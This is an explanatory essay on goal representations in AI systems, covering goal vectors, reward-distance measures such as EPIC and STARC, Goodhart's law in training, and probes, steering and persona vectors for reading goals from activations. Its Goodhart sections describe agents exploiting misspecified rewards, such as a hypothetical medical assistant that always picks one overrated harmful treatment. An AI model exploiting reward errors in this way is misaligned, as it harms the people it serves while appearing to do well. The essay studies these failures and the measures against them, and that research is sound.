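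Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of a state and an action. A board of 100 squares with four moves from each needs at least 400. A continuous world has infinitely many pairs, so no network can represent every reward in it exactly. With fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted value can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. For example, the robot with two coordinates would still have a z of zero if the kitchen earned 3,000 and the cellar −3,000.

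Training is also difficult because F predicts where the policy will lead, while the policy uses F to choose actions, so each changes whenever the other does. Zheng and colleagues show that the usual proof of convergence therefore fails, though they leave open whether the method converges anyway. When they trained it for 100,000 steps in a world with three states and three actions, where they could calculate the right answers, errors remained. The learned values also did not respond correctly when the researchers rescaled a reward or added a constant to it. These changes leave the goal the same, so the agent was treating different descriptions of one goal as slightly different goals.

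Zheng and colleagues' remedy, *one-step FB*, learns F and B for one fixed policy, the one that produced the training data, and then improves on that policy once for each new goal. In the three-state world, its errors fell to a ten-millionth or less. Across ten larger sets of simulated tasks, by their calculation, it scored 24% higher on average than the original method. A four-legged robot's score rose from 246 to 645, but a walking robot's fell from 400 to 379. One-step FB can also fall short of the best policy when reaching it would take several rounds of improvement.

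*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) applies these vectors to a body that is much harder to control, a simulated human with 24 rigid parts. The model, Meta Motivo, accepts a reward, a pose to reach or a recorded movement to imitate, and turns each into a point on the same high-dimensional sphere. A pose's vector is its B, and a movement's vector is the average B of its frames. The researchers report that Meta Motivo was competitive with methods trained for specific tasks and outperformed other general-purpose ones.

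Tirinzoni and colleagues had to restrict which behaviours Meta Motivo learned, because with few dimensions or too little varied experience, the original method tends to settle on a handful of policies of little use. They therefore trained the model partly to resemble recordings of human movement. As a result, a point on its sphere represents a task as a humanlike body would do it, which mixes the goal with a style of reaching it. Averaging over a movement's frames also discards their order, so shuffling the frames gives the same vector. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) describes another variant, FB-AWARE, that encodes a task in stages, so that fine details can depend on its coarser features.

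### Planning by distance to a goal

An agent can also use a goal vector by predicting the outcome of each possible action, representing that outcome in the same space as the goal, and picking the action whose outcome is nearest to the goal. *Where do goals come from?* (Rolf and Asada, 2014) expresses the reward for an action as the negative squared distance between its outcome and the goal, plus one term that depends only on the action, such as effort, and another that depends only on the situation.

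For example, a robot arm might have to put a cup at (5, 2). Pushing the cup would leave it at (3, 2), a squared distance of 4 from the goal, and lifting it would leave it at (5, 3), a squared distance of 1. The arm lifts the cup unless the penalty for the extra effort is more than 3. Two arms with the same goal point can therefore act differently if one penalizes effort more heavily, even though the distance between their goal points is zero.

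Rolf and Asada argue that any reward function can take this form if one chooses the space freely. For a finite table of situations and actions, one can represent each action as a vector with a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 elsewhere, and set the goal point for each situation to half its row of rewards. The reward for an action then equals 1, plus a number that depends only on the situation, minus the squared distance between the action's vector and the goal point.

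This makes goal points easy to find but hard to interpret. An observer could fit a goal point to any agent that maximises a reward, even one that looks up its rewards in a table and computes no distances. The points are also not unique, because doubling the action vectors and halving the goal points gives the same rewards after similar corrections. Rolf and Asada had a practical use in mind, and found that goals learned this way were effective summaries for a program that recommends news articles.

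Learned distances are useful when the task is to reach a particular state. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, a method called HILP, which explicitly learns how far states are from goals, scored 30 on a set of tasks with a cube, while one-step FB scored 3.

### Distances that depend on the agent

The distance from a state to a goal often differs from the distance back. On a one-way street, the next house may be ten metres ahead, but returning from it means driving round the block. The straight-line distance between two vectors is the same in both directions, so no arrangement of points can reproduce both driving distances exactly.

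*A space of goals* (Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues, 2022) starts with an agent that loses one point for every step. Its smallest possible loss in getting from a state to a goal is never negative and is zero only at the goal. A detour cannot reduce it. A measure with these properties is called a *quasi-metric*, which, unlike a true metric, does not have to be symmetric.

The researchers then add the information needed to make decisions, measured in bits. A decision needs more information the further it departs from the agent's usual mix of actions on the way to that goal. If an agent goes right half the time overall but must always go right in one square, the decision in that square needs 1 bit.

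On a five-by-five grid, the centre is four steps from each corner in either direction. But for an agent optimised mainly for speed, going from a corner to the centre takes 5.42 bits of decisions, while the reverse takes 1.42. The agent has to choose its moves more carefully to stop in the centre, because on the way to a corner it needs only two of the four moves and the walls stop it from overshooting.

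Archer and colleagues drew maps that placed an agent's states close together if travelling between them incurred a small total penalty for steps and decisions. They averaged the penalties in the two directions to make a map possible. As the penalty for decisions rose relative to the penalty for steps, the flat board curled up like a sheet wrapped round a ball, and its corners moved towards one another. The corners would have moved apart if hitting a wall had been penalised.

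When decisions are penalised very heavily, even the rule that a detour never lowers the total penalty fails. In one case, an agent in a corner had to reach the square next to it. Because adapting its moves to its position was penalised so heavily, it used nearly the same mix of actions everywhere, kept bumping into the walls, and had only about a 1.6% chance per step of reaching the goal. Its total penalty was 73.9. With a diagonal neighbour as a first stop and a separate policy for each leg, the total fell to 10.92, not counting any penalty for switching policies.

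Two agents with the same goal and starting point can be at different distances from the goal if one finds decisions harder. A developer who used state-to-goal distances to compare agents' goals would mistake this difference in ability for a difference in goals.

### Knowing the distance but not the direction

Even an exact distance to a goal may not be enough to choose a move, as in the grid world where an agent carries cubes. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* also gives a simpler example on a number line. An agent is at 0, and its goal is either +1 or −1. The distance is 1 in both cases, so an agent whose vector contains only the distance cannot tell whether to move right or left. If the two goals are equally likely, the agent is missing exactly 1 bit of information about which way to move.

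The researchers call a representation *action-sufficient* if an agent that knows its situation and the vector would learn nothing more about the best action from seeing the full goal. They prove that a vector can preserve the value of every situation without meeting this condition. Further training of the policy cannot then recover the missing information, because goals that require different actions share the same vector.

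Conversely, the agent in the grid world tended to succeed with a representation that kept only directions, such as "left and up", and discarded all distances. A vector can therefore be good enough to guide an agent to its goal without being useful for measuring how far it has to go.

The researchers also tested larger systems in which a planner passes each intermediate goal to a controller as a vector. The usual method trains these vectors to predict value. Training them together with the controller to predict good actions instead raised the success rate from 5% to 53% on one set of cube tasks that the agent saw only as images, and from 1% to 28% on a task with four cubes. Controllers that used the value-based vectors did markedly worse even when the researchers replaced the planner with one that supplied correct intermediate goals.

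Keeping every detail of the goal can also hurt performance. With three cubes, the system succeeded 23% of the time when given the raw description of each goal, compared with 41% when given action-based vectors, because the raw descriptions made the planner predict many irrelevant details. On one task with two cubes, however, a simpler method without compressed vectors succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 43% for the best version that used them.

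### Goals as models of a desired world

A utility function scores every outcome, but some goals may not be detailed enough to determine all those scores. *On Goal-Models*, a forum post, proposes treating a goal as a *goal-model*, which is the same kind of model as a world-model but represents how the agent wants the world to be. The idea draws on predictive processing, a theory that treats both beliefs and goals as models that generate predictions. On this view, we can ask how far an agent's belief about the world is from its goal, and whether the gap is shrinking.

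The post describes utility functions as "global but shallow" and goal-models as "local but deep". A utility function can rate nearly any world, but usually by simple features such as people's welfare. An architect's goal-model of a great cathedral includes how every part should fit with the others. The architect may always know what would bring the building closer to that ideal, but not whether a 60% chance of one flawed cathedral is better than a 40% chance of another.

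Goal-models work best near the goal. A rocket locked onto a target keeps correcting its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss on each side. A school student who wants to run a large company is too far from that goal to steer this way and has to choose between whole plans. If human goals are like this, people might use a space of goals to see which nearby changes bring a system closer to what they want, even if the space gives no meaningful number for goals that are far apart.

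The post describes its idea as fairly undeveloped and lacking an account of what a world-model is, so it gives no coordinates. One commenter suggested a toy version using *decision transformers*, which are models trained to predict records of agents' behavior, such as Atari games. A user specifies that the player eventually wins, and the model predicts the player's next move. The model needs no utility function and often plays decently. But the commenter noted that it doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to lead to a win, because its predictions also reflect how players usually behave.

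### Models with no input for a goal

Developers who use Meta Motivo or successor features know where the goal vector is because they put it there. A language model usually receives its task as text, mixed with the rest of the conversation, and has no activations reserved by design for the goal. The systems in this section show that a network can turn a goal vector into competent behaviour, but not that a network trained in another way would form such a vector. Researchers can only find that out by looking inside the network.

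Even when an agent is built to receive its goal as a vector, the vector can be hard to interpret. A forward-backward system's space can be rotated by any angle without changing the agent's behaviour. One coordinate might therefore mix a preference for the kitchen with a dislike of stairs, and a second training run might mix them differently, so comparing the goals of two such agents requires matching up their spaces. If the agents learned in different buildings, their vectors also refer to different sets of places.

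Distances within one agent's space are easier to interpret. Training pushes B's coordinates to be uncorrelated and equal in scale. When they are, the straight-line distance between two goal vectors, before any rescaling, equals the root-mean-square difference between their rewards over the agent's experience. This excludes any part of the rewards that B cannot express. As with the power station's rare meltdown, a disaster that never happened during exploration adds nothing to the distance.

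The vector an agent receives represents only what someone asked for. In Touati and Ollivier's maze, the agent that used 25-dimensional vectors received the vector for the correct square but often stopped beside it. Comparing that vector with the intended one would not have revealed the failure, because the distance between them would have been zero.

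## Measuring the distance between two goals

Subtracting one reward function from another at every step does not reliably measure the distance between two goals, because the size of the differences depends on the scale of the rewards, which does not affect the goal. If one robot gains 0.01 for reaching its charger and another loses 0.01, their rewards differ by only 0.02, although they have opposite goals.

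Rescaling both reward functions to the same length, as with the travellers' ratings, solves this problem. But rewards on single steps can also differ through *potential shaping*, a bonus for progress whose total over a whole run doesn't depend on the route. Designers often add this bonus because it makes training easier. Suppose a robot starts six metres from its charger, and the designer adds 1 to its reward for each metre it moves closer and subtracts 1 for each metre it moves away. However much the robot wanders, its bonuses will add up to 6 when it arrives.

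In general, the designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over an endless run, all the potentials cancel except the starting situation's, which no policy can change, so the best policy stays the same. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1999 proof by Andrew Ng and colleagues that any other added bonus changes the best policy for some reward in some environment.

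Suppose a robot can move between a hall and a kitchen or stay where it is. It earns a reward of 1 for every step that ends in the kitchen. The discount factor is 0.5, and the designer gives the kitchen a potential of 2 and the hall a potential of 0.

| Move | Plain reward | Reward with bonus | Canonical form of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
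| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under either reward function, the robot's best policy is to go to the kitchen and stay. This is true even though the robot earns nothing for staying when the bonus is included, which might make its goal seem to be arriving in the kitchen rather than being there.

### EPIC

The last column of the table comes from a method that Gleave and colleagues call Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first converts each reward function R to a canonical form, which is the same with or without shaping:

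C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for situations and actions drawn at random, and E for the average over them. In the column with the bonus, moves out of the hall earn 1 on average, moves out of the kitchen earn −1, and all moves together earn 0. The canonical reward for going from the hall to the kitchen is therefore 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0 = 0.5. For the plain reward, all three averages are 0.5, which gives 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.5. The bonus cancels because raising a room's potential lowers the reward for every move out of it by the same amount, and so also lowers the average EPIC subtracts.

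EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of moves. The correlation is 1 if the rewards rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposites. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. The two reward columns in the table describe the same goal, but without the canonical form their correlation is 0.71, which would put them 0.38 apart. Mathematicians call EPIC's distance a *pseudometric* because it can be zero between two different reward functions.

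The correlation is the cosine of the angle between two goals, as on the sphere of utilities. Ana's and Carla's tastes in holidays are 60 degrees apart, so their correlation is 0.5 and the distance between them is √(0.5/2) = 0.5. Unrelated goals are 90 degrees apart, at a distance of 0.71. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that almost all pairs of reward functions are close to 90 degrees apart, so a distance of 0.15 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

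EPIC can distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour, like those of the two robots walking north. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A if it can, but if A is unreachable it goes to C, the user's worst option. If we score the options 2, 1 and 0 in each order of preference, the EPIC distance between the two goals is 0.5, even when A is available.

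Gleave and colleagues used several methods to learn a reward function for a maze in which an agent must get round a wall to reach a goal. They measured each learned reward's distance from the true one, then trained a new agent on the learned reward. Rewards learned from labelled steps and from comparisons between runs were 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward, and agents trained on them scored −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward. Two rewards inferred from demonstrations were 0.57 and 0.78 away, and their agents scored −27 and −31. Low distances also predicted good scores after the researchers moved the wall.

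The researchers also built a reward function, "Mirage", designed to make the method fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Measured on moves from random exploration, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, less than that of the reward learned from labelled steps. Measured on an expert's moves, which went straight to the real goal, it was 0.00005. Yet an agent trained on Mirage scored −30. The distance rose to 0.40 only when the researchers mixed random and expert moves.

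The EPIC distance bounds *regret*, which is how much worse a policy does on the desired goal than the best policy available. An agent that follows the best policy for the wrong reward has a regret of at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ is the typical size of the desired rewards. K is the largest factor by which either reward's best policy makes a move more common than it is in the comparison data. If the data cover all moves evenly, K can be as large as the number of situations squared times the number of actions.

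### Moves that cannot happen

EPIC computes its averages over randomly paired situations, so it may include the reward a home robot would get for teleporting across a room. A handwritten reward function can give a sensible value for this move, but a learned one was never trained on such moves and may return any number. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses a model of the environment to pick next situations that could plausibly follow.

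In a simulation of a robot arm, an agent trained on a reward learned from labelled steps scored 82, the same as one trained on the true reward. An agent trained on a reward learned from comparisons scored 33. On random moves, EPIC placed the worse reward closer to the true one, at a distance of 0.165 compared with 0.182 for the better reward. DARD ordered them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the worse reward and 0.050 for the better one.

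DARD assumes that the environment will stay much the same after the comparison, whereas EPIC allows for any change in how actions work. Wulfe and colleagues also found DARD unsuitable where all nearby moves earn almost the same reward, as when a robot arm moves a millimetre at a time, because noise in the learned reward is then larger than the real differences.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of data that contain few of the possible moves. Suppose the data for the robot in two rooms include no move from the kitchen to the hall, and we average only over the moves in the data. The averages then no longer cancel the bonus, so the distance between the plain and shaped rewards is about 0.15, even though they represent the same goal.

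### What STARC guarantees

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), short for Standardised Reward Comparison, defines a family of distances between reward functions. Each involves canonicalising the two functions, normalising them to a standard size, and comparing the results. Besides potential shaping, canonicalising must also remove differences in how an action's reward depends on chance when the average reward is the same. For example, a robot that earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails earns the same on average as one that earns 5 either way.

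One suitable canonical form measures how much better each action is than continuing with some fixed policy, such as moving at random. In the plain version of the two-room example, random moves earn 0.5 per step on average, for a discounted total of 1 from either room. Going to the kitchen earns 1 now, and the random moves after it add 0.5 × 1 after discounting, so its canonical reward is 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, as in the table.

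Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. If training replaces one policy with another that scores at least as well on the model's goal, the score on the desired goal can fall by at most U × d × range, where d is the distance, range is the gap between the best and worst possible scores on the desired goal, and U is a constant for that environment. For some such pair of policies, the score falls by at least L × d × range, where L is another positive constant. Any two distances with both guarantees differ by at most constant factors, so in this sense STARC settles how to measure the distance between rewards in a given finite environment.

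EPIC lacks both guarantees. Its own bound is relative to the size of the rewards, which may be much larger than the range an agent can affect. For example, suppose a kitchen robot's reward function gives a million points for walking through a wall, which is impossible, and 1 point for washing the dishes rather than smashing them. A second function gives the same reward for walking through the wall but 1 point for smashing the dishes rather than washing them. If the comparison includes impossible moves, the EPIC distance between the two functions will be very small, even though a robot trained on the second will smash every dish. The EPIC distance can also be positive for two rewards that rank all policies identically.

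DARD has no proven bound on regret. Skalse and colleagues also show that it can still depend on impossible moves. In their example, an agent cycles through three situations in a fixed order whatever it does, so all policies are equally good. Yet the DARD distance between two rewards that differ only on impossible moves is positive.

STARC's guarantees are stronger because each distance is defined for one specific environment. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment, since in some environments actions make no difference and regret is always zero. A developer worried about unfamiliar environments would therefore have to compute a STARC distance for each one.

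Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. Measuring distance is harder in larger environments. In a robot-arm simulation, the researchers estimated a STARC distance by sampling, on a scale where opposite goals are 2 apart. The estimate was 0.90 between a reward and its shaped version, which should be zero apart, and 1.71 between the reward and its opposite. The sampled distances put the rewards in the expected order, but their sizes were not reliable.

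### One bad outcome among 101

Suppose an AI medical assistant must choose one of 101 treatments. The desired goal gives +1 to each of the 50 that help and −1 to each of the 51 that harm. The assistant's goal is the same, except that it gives +2 to one of the harmful treatments.

This is a one-off choice with no progress bonus to cancel, so the EPIC distance depends only on the correlation between the two lists. Their standard deviations are 1.000 and 1.015, and the average product of their deviations from the mean is 0.970. The correlation ρ is therefore 0.970/(1.000 × 1.015), or about 0.957, which puts the goals only 17 degrees apart and gives a distance of √(0.043/2), about 0.15.

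An assistant that maximises the model's goal will always choose the harmful treatment worth +2. No treatment is worse under the desired goal, so picking at random would do better on average. The assistant's regret is 2, which is the full difference between the best and worst treatments under the desired goal.

Adding more treatments makes the distance more misleading. With *n* treatments, about half of them helpful, the distance is roughly 1.5/√*n*, which is 0.015 for 10,001 treatments and 0.0015 for a million, but the regret is still 2. A bound of the form U × distance × range therefore needs a U of at least 7 for 101 treatments, 67 for 10,001 and about 670 for a million. This doesn't contradict STARC's theorem, because U can depend on the environment, and the proof assumes finitely many situations and actions. With 101 treatments, K is 101, so EPIC's bound on regret is 16 × 101 × 0.147,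 or about 238. That is useless, because the worst possible regret is 2. With 10,001 treatments, the distance is ten times smaller, but the bound rises to about 2,400.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024), subtitled "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret", treats the general problem. A better learning algorithm may not help. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that for every method of learning from a fixed dataset, some true reward forces a regret of order √(Cε), plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. Here ε is the error of the best reward function the method considers, and C is a constant. If we set C to the number of treatments, *n*, which is the factor by which a free optimiser can overuse one of them, and ε to the average squared error of 9/*n*, then √(Cε) is 3 for any *n*, because the optimiser's ability to exploit the error grows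 as fast as the average error shrinks.

Averaging hides the error, so a developer could measure the largest disagreement on any one treatment instead. If we subtract each goal's mean and divide by its range, this distance is about 1.2, however many treatments there are. In a one-off choice, the regret as a share of the range is at most twice this distance. The largest disagreement is also a STARC distance, so for any fixed number of treatments it agrees with the average-based distance up to a constant factor, but with a million treatments that factor is nearly 800.

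Using the largest disagreement also has drawbacks. The assistant agrees with the desired goal about every treatment but one, yet this measure puts its goal further from the desired goal than the exact opposite goal, which is at about 1.0. The measure can also be a poor guide to typical regret. When Skalse and colleagues combined EPIC's canonical form with measures based on the largest values, the correlation with regret fell from 0.778 to 0.052. Someone would also have to check every treatment, because any sample that missed the bad one would give a distance of zero.

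### How training reaches the disagreement

Exam results may reflect what students know until the incentives are strong enough to make them cheat, which is a familiar case of Goodhart's law. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why the law also applies to agents. It describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later steps for less. This list of frequencies, called the policy's *occupancy measure*, can be treated as a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A policy's total reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that situation, so training pushes the point in a fixed direction until it hits a face and has to slide along it.

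Suppose a robot's battery holds 12 units of charge, and it uses 2 to wash a floor and 1 to wash a window. The owner cares only about floors, but the robot's reward counts floors and windows equally, so the two goals are 45 degrees apart. At first, training increases the number of both floors and windows washed, until the robot washes 4 of each and uses the whole battery. It can then increase its reward only by washing fewer floors, and each floor it skips frees enough charge for two windows. It ends up washing 12 windows and no floors, so the owner's score, which had risen from 0 to 4, falls back to 0.

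If each window earned only 0.4 as much as a floor, the angle would be 22 degrees. Giving up a floor would then lose 1 and gain 0.8, so training would move the other way, towards 6 floors. A modest change in the angle can therefore turn a harmless error into a complete failure. The angle at which this happens depends on which outcomes are possible as well as on the goals.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in a range of small simulated environments, with pairs of true and training rewards at various angles to each other. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the training reward harder. This was less likely when the angle between the two rewards was smaller.

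They also derived a rule for when to stop training. If the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, training is safe as long as the reward gained per unit of movement is at least sin θ times the length of the training reward, measured after removing any part that cannot affect the choice of policy. For the robot with equal rewards, the threshold is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. The reward rises by 1.41 per unit of movement at first, but only by 0.45 once the battery runs out, so training stops at 4 floors.

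For the assistant with 101 treatments, the same rule stops training when the assistant no longer picks the 50 harmful treatments other than the overrated one, but still chooses widely among the rest. At that point, the assistant picks the overrated treatment about 3% of the time and scores 0.94 on average by the desired goal. If training continued to the end, it would score −1.

The rule can also stop training that would have helped. If windows earn 0.4, the rule stops training when the robot manages 5 floors and 2 windows before the battery runs out, although further training would have led to 6 floors. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, stopping early prevented every fall in the true reward but lost between 10% and 44% of it on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the true angle is larger than the developer assumed.

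### Whether an aligned system is exempt

TristanTrim's 2024 plan would give an AI a vector of human values as its target. A commenter asked how a system would optimise for those values, what its feedback signal would be, and how anyone would stop Goodhart's law from corrupting it. TristanTrim replied that the law applies only to misaligned systems. In TristanTrim's example, two friends like the same muffins, and when one bakes some, the other has nothing to fear because they share a goal. TristanTrim agreed that the hard part is giving the system that goal.

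The reply is right if the distance is exactly zero, because by STARC's theorem the two goals then rank every policy in the same order, and no amount of optimisation can improve one at the expense of the other. But it is wrong if "aligned" includes near misses like the assistant's goal, which agrees with the desired one about 100 treatments out of 101, and with a million treatments would agree about all but one. The friends may both love muffins with carrot, apple and walnut, but if one of them has become allergic to walnuts, the muffins can harm that friend however skilled the baker is.

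The reply therefore makes the plan depend on precision that its method doesn't guarantee. Even proving that the chosen vector lies within the region of human targets would not be enough, because that region can contain different goals. TristanTrim also expects the finished system to outmanoeuvre every other agent, and small errors matter most in a free optimiser of that kind.

### When a small distance is enough

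The same distance can be informative if the system optimises less. Suppose the assistant picks at random from the 51 treatments that score highest by its own goal. These include the overrated one, but their average score by the desired goal is (50 − 1)/51, or 0.96.

More generally, suppose a policy can make no outcome more than *k* times as likely as it was in the data used to measure the distance D. Its regret in a one-off choice, compared with any other policy under the same limit, is at most 4√*k* × D, in standard deviations of the desired goal. With a million treatments and *k* = 2, this bound is less than 0.01. An optimiser without this limit can make one treatment a million times as likely, which raises the bound to 6. That guarantees nothing, because the whole range is only 2. Anyone reporting a correlation-based distance should therefore state which outcomes it covers and how far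 the system can depart from them.

Developers who train language models on human feedback often penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if very large errors in the reward are rare enough (the error is *light-tailed*), loosening this penalty lets the best policies achieve arbitrarily high true utility. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

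Suppose one harmful treatment in a million earns a reward of a billion instead of 2. An assistant that normally chooses at random could instead pick that treatment 1% of the time, which would raise its average reward to ten million while diverging from random choice by only about 0.12 bits. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of the reward models they tested were consistent with light tails, but warned that this might not hold for future sources of reward.

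What the penalty compares also matters. A delivery robot that takes a different turn at one junction has changed few of its action probabilities, but it may spend the rest of the day in another town. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore limits changes in the occupancy measure. In all its test environments, the training reward correlated with the true reward under an ordinary starting policy. Unrestricted optimisation broke this correlation and left the agents with less true reward than the starting policy earned. Keeping the occupancy measure close to that of the starting policy could prevent this and still improve the true reward.

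Distances are also useful when the result will be optimised only lightly. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends using them to compare learned rewards with the true rewards in datasets that include them, because this avoids training a policy for each comparison. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) uses EPIC to match skills an agent has already learned to a new task. If the distance is misleading, the agent may start with the wrong skill, but its starting performance can be no worse than that of its least suitable skill.

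## Reading a goal from a model's activations

Distances such as EPIC and STARC compare reward functions that researchers already have. A language model doesn't contain a reward function that anyone can look up, so developers have to infer its goal from its behaviour or activations.

### Directions, probes and steering

Most methods for reading activations rely on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activation space. Under this hypothesis, activations lie further along a concept's direction when the concept is more strongly present.

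A simple way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. Suppose a network's three neurons average (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) while it writes polite replies and (0.3, 0.2, 0.8) while it writes rude ones. The difference, (0.6, 0, −0.4), is a candidate direction for politeness. To score a new reply, we multiply each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and add the products. A reply with activations (0.8, 0.5, 0.4) scores 0.32, which is close to the average polite reply's 0.38 and far from the average rude reply's −0.14.

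To train a probe, researchers run the model on many labelled texts, record its activations, and adjust the probe until its predictions match the labels. They then test the probe on new texts. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, so its weights define a direction in activation space. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network that can detect more complicated patterns, but it may also compute an answer that the model itself never computed.

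A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers therefore test a direction by steering, which means adding it to the model's activations. Adding the politeness direction to the average rude activations turns them into the average polite ones. If the model uses this direction, it should then write more politely.

### A network that looks for cheese

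*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find a goal inside a trained agent. It studied a network that had learned to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

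Whether the network went to the cheese or the corner depended on the maze. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes split, the researchers could predict its choice 82% of the time from three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71% of the time. A single point in a goal space would describe this network badly, because its goal changes with the maze.

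Halfway through the network, 32,768 activations form 128 small grids, and 11 of these grids had high values at the position of the cheese. When the researchers raised a single activation in one of the 11 grids, the network often went to the matching place in the maze instead of to the real cheese. Replacing all 11 grids with those from another maze changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Moving the real cheese redirected the network more reliably than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

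Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a "top-right" vector drew the network towards that corner, but subtracting it did not keep the network away. These vectors can change the network's behaviour, but adding or subtracting them does not simply strengthen or weaken a goal.

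### Persona vectors

In 2025 Anthropic published a method for finding *persona vectors*, which are directions for character traits in language models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to find out when these directions form.

To find a vector for "evil", researchers write one instruction that tells the model to be evil and another that tells it to be harmless. Moskvoretskii and colleagues combined five phrasings of each instruction with 20 prompts, which gave 100 replies per persona. Another model rated each reply from 0 to 100 for whether it showed the intended trait and whether it made sense, and the researchers discarded low-scoring replies. They averaged the activations at one layer over all the words of each remaining reply. The persona vector is the average for the evil replies minus the average for the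 harmless ones.

To test the vector, the researchers scale it to a fixed fraction of the activations' usual size and add it to the activations at that layer while the model answers new, neutral prompts. The judge then rates the answers again. If a steered model advises someone who has found a lost wallet to keep the cash, its evil score goes up. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes using vectors to monitor a model's traits, and subtracting a vector to suppress a trait that later training introduced by accident.

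Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. Persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of *pretraining*, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished chatbot. The vector for evil reached its full effect early, but the one for humour still had little effect at the end.

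The earliest vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with their final versions, an angle of about 73 degrees. Unrelated directions, like most pairs of reward functions, are close to 90 degrees apart, so 73 degrees indicates a real resemblance. But the angle is larger than the 60 degrees between Ana's and Carla's holiday goals, even though the early and final vectors steer the model towards the same trait. Different ways of eliciting a persona also produced vectors that captured different facets of it. The angle between two persona vectors therefore depends on when and how researchers extracted them, as well as on the traits.

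A model needs some representation of evil to predict what a villain in a novel will say next, so finding a vector for evil does not show that the model is evil. OLMo had such a representation long before anyone trained it to be an assistant. Evidence about the assistant's own character has to come from how far its activations lie along the vector in ordinary use.

### Finding the goal square in a language model

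*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests whether researchers can recover a goal they gave a model. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, was given a text map with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal. It had to reach the goal in as few moves as possible, choosing one move at a time. The maps ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from empty rooms to dense mazes. For each of 30 combinations of size and density, the researchers made 10 maps and ran the model 10 times on each.

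The model made more mistakes on larger and denser maps. Rotating or reflecting a map, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests its moves depended on the task rather than on accidental features such as whether the goal was on the left.

A useless key influenced the model more. When the model needed a key to unlock a door on its route, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. On maps with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of these runs, compared with 76% on the same maps without a key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction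 to reach the goal did not always override this association.

The researchers recorded activations at three positions in the text just before the model began to reason about a move. A probe used these activations and a square's coordinates to predict whether the square was a wall, an open space, the model's position, the goal or outside the map. Repeating this for every square produced a picture of the map as the model represented it.

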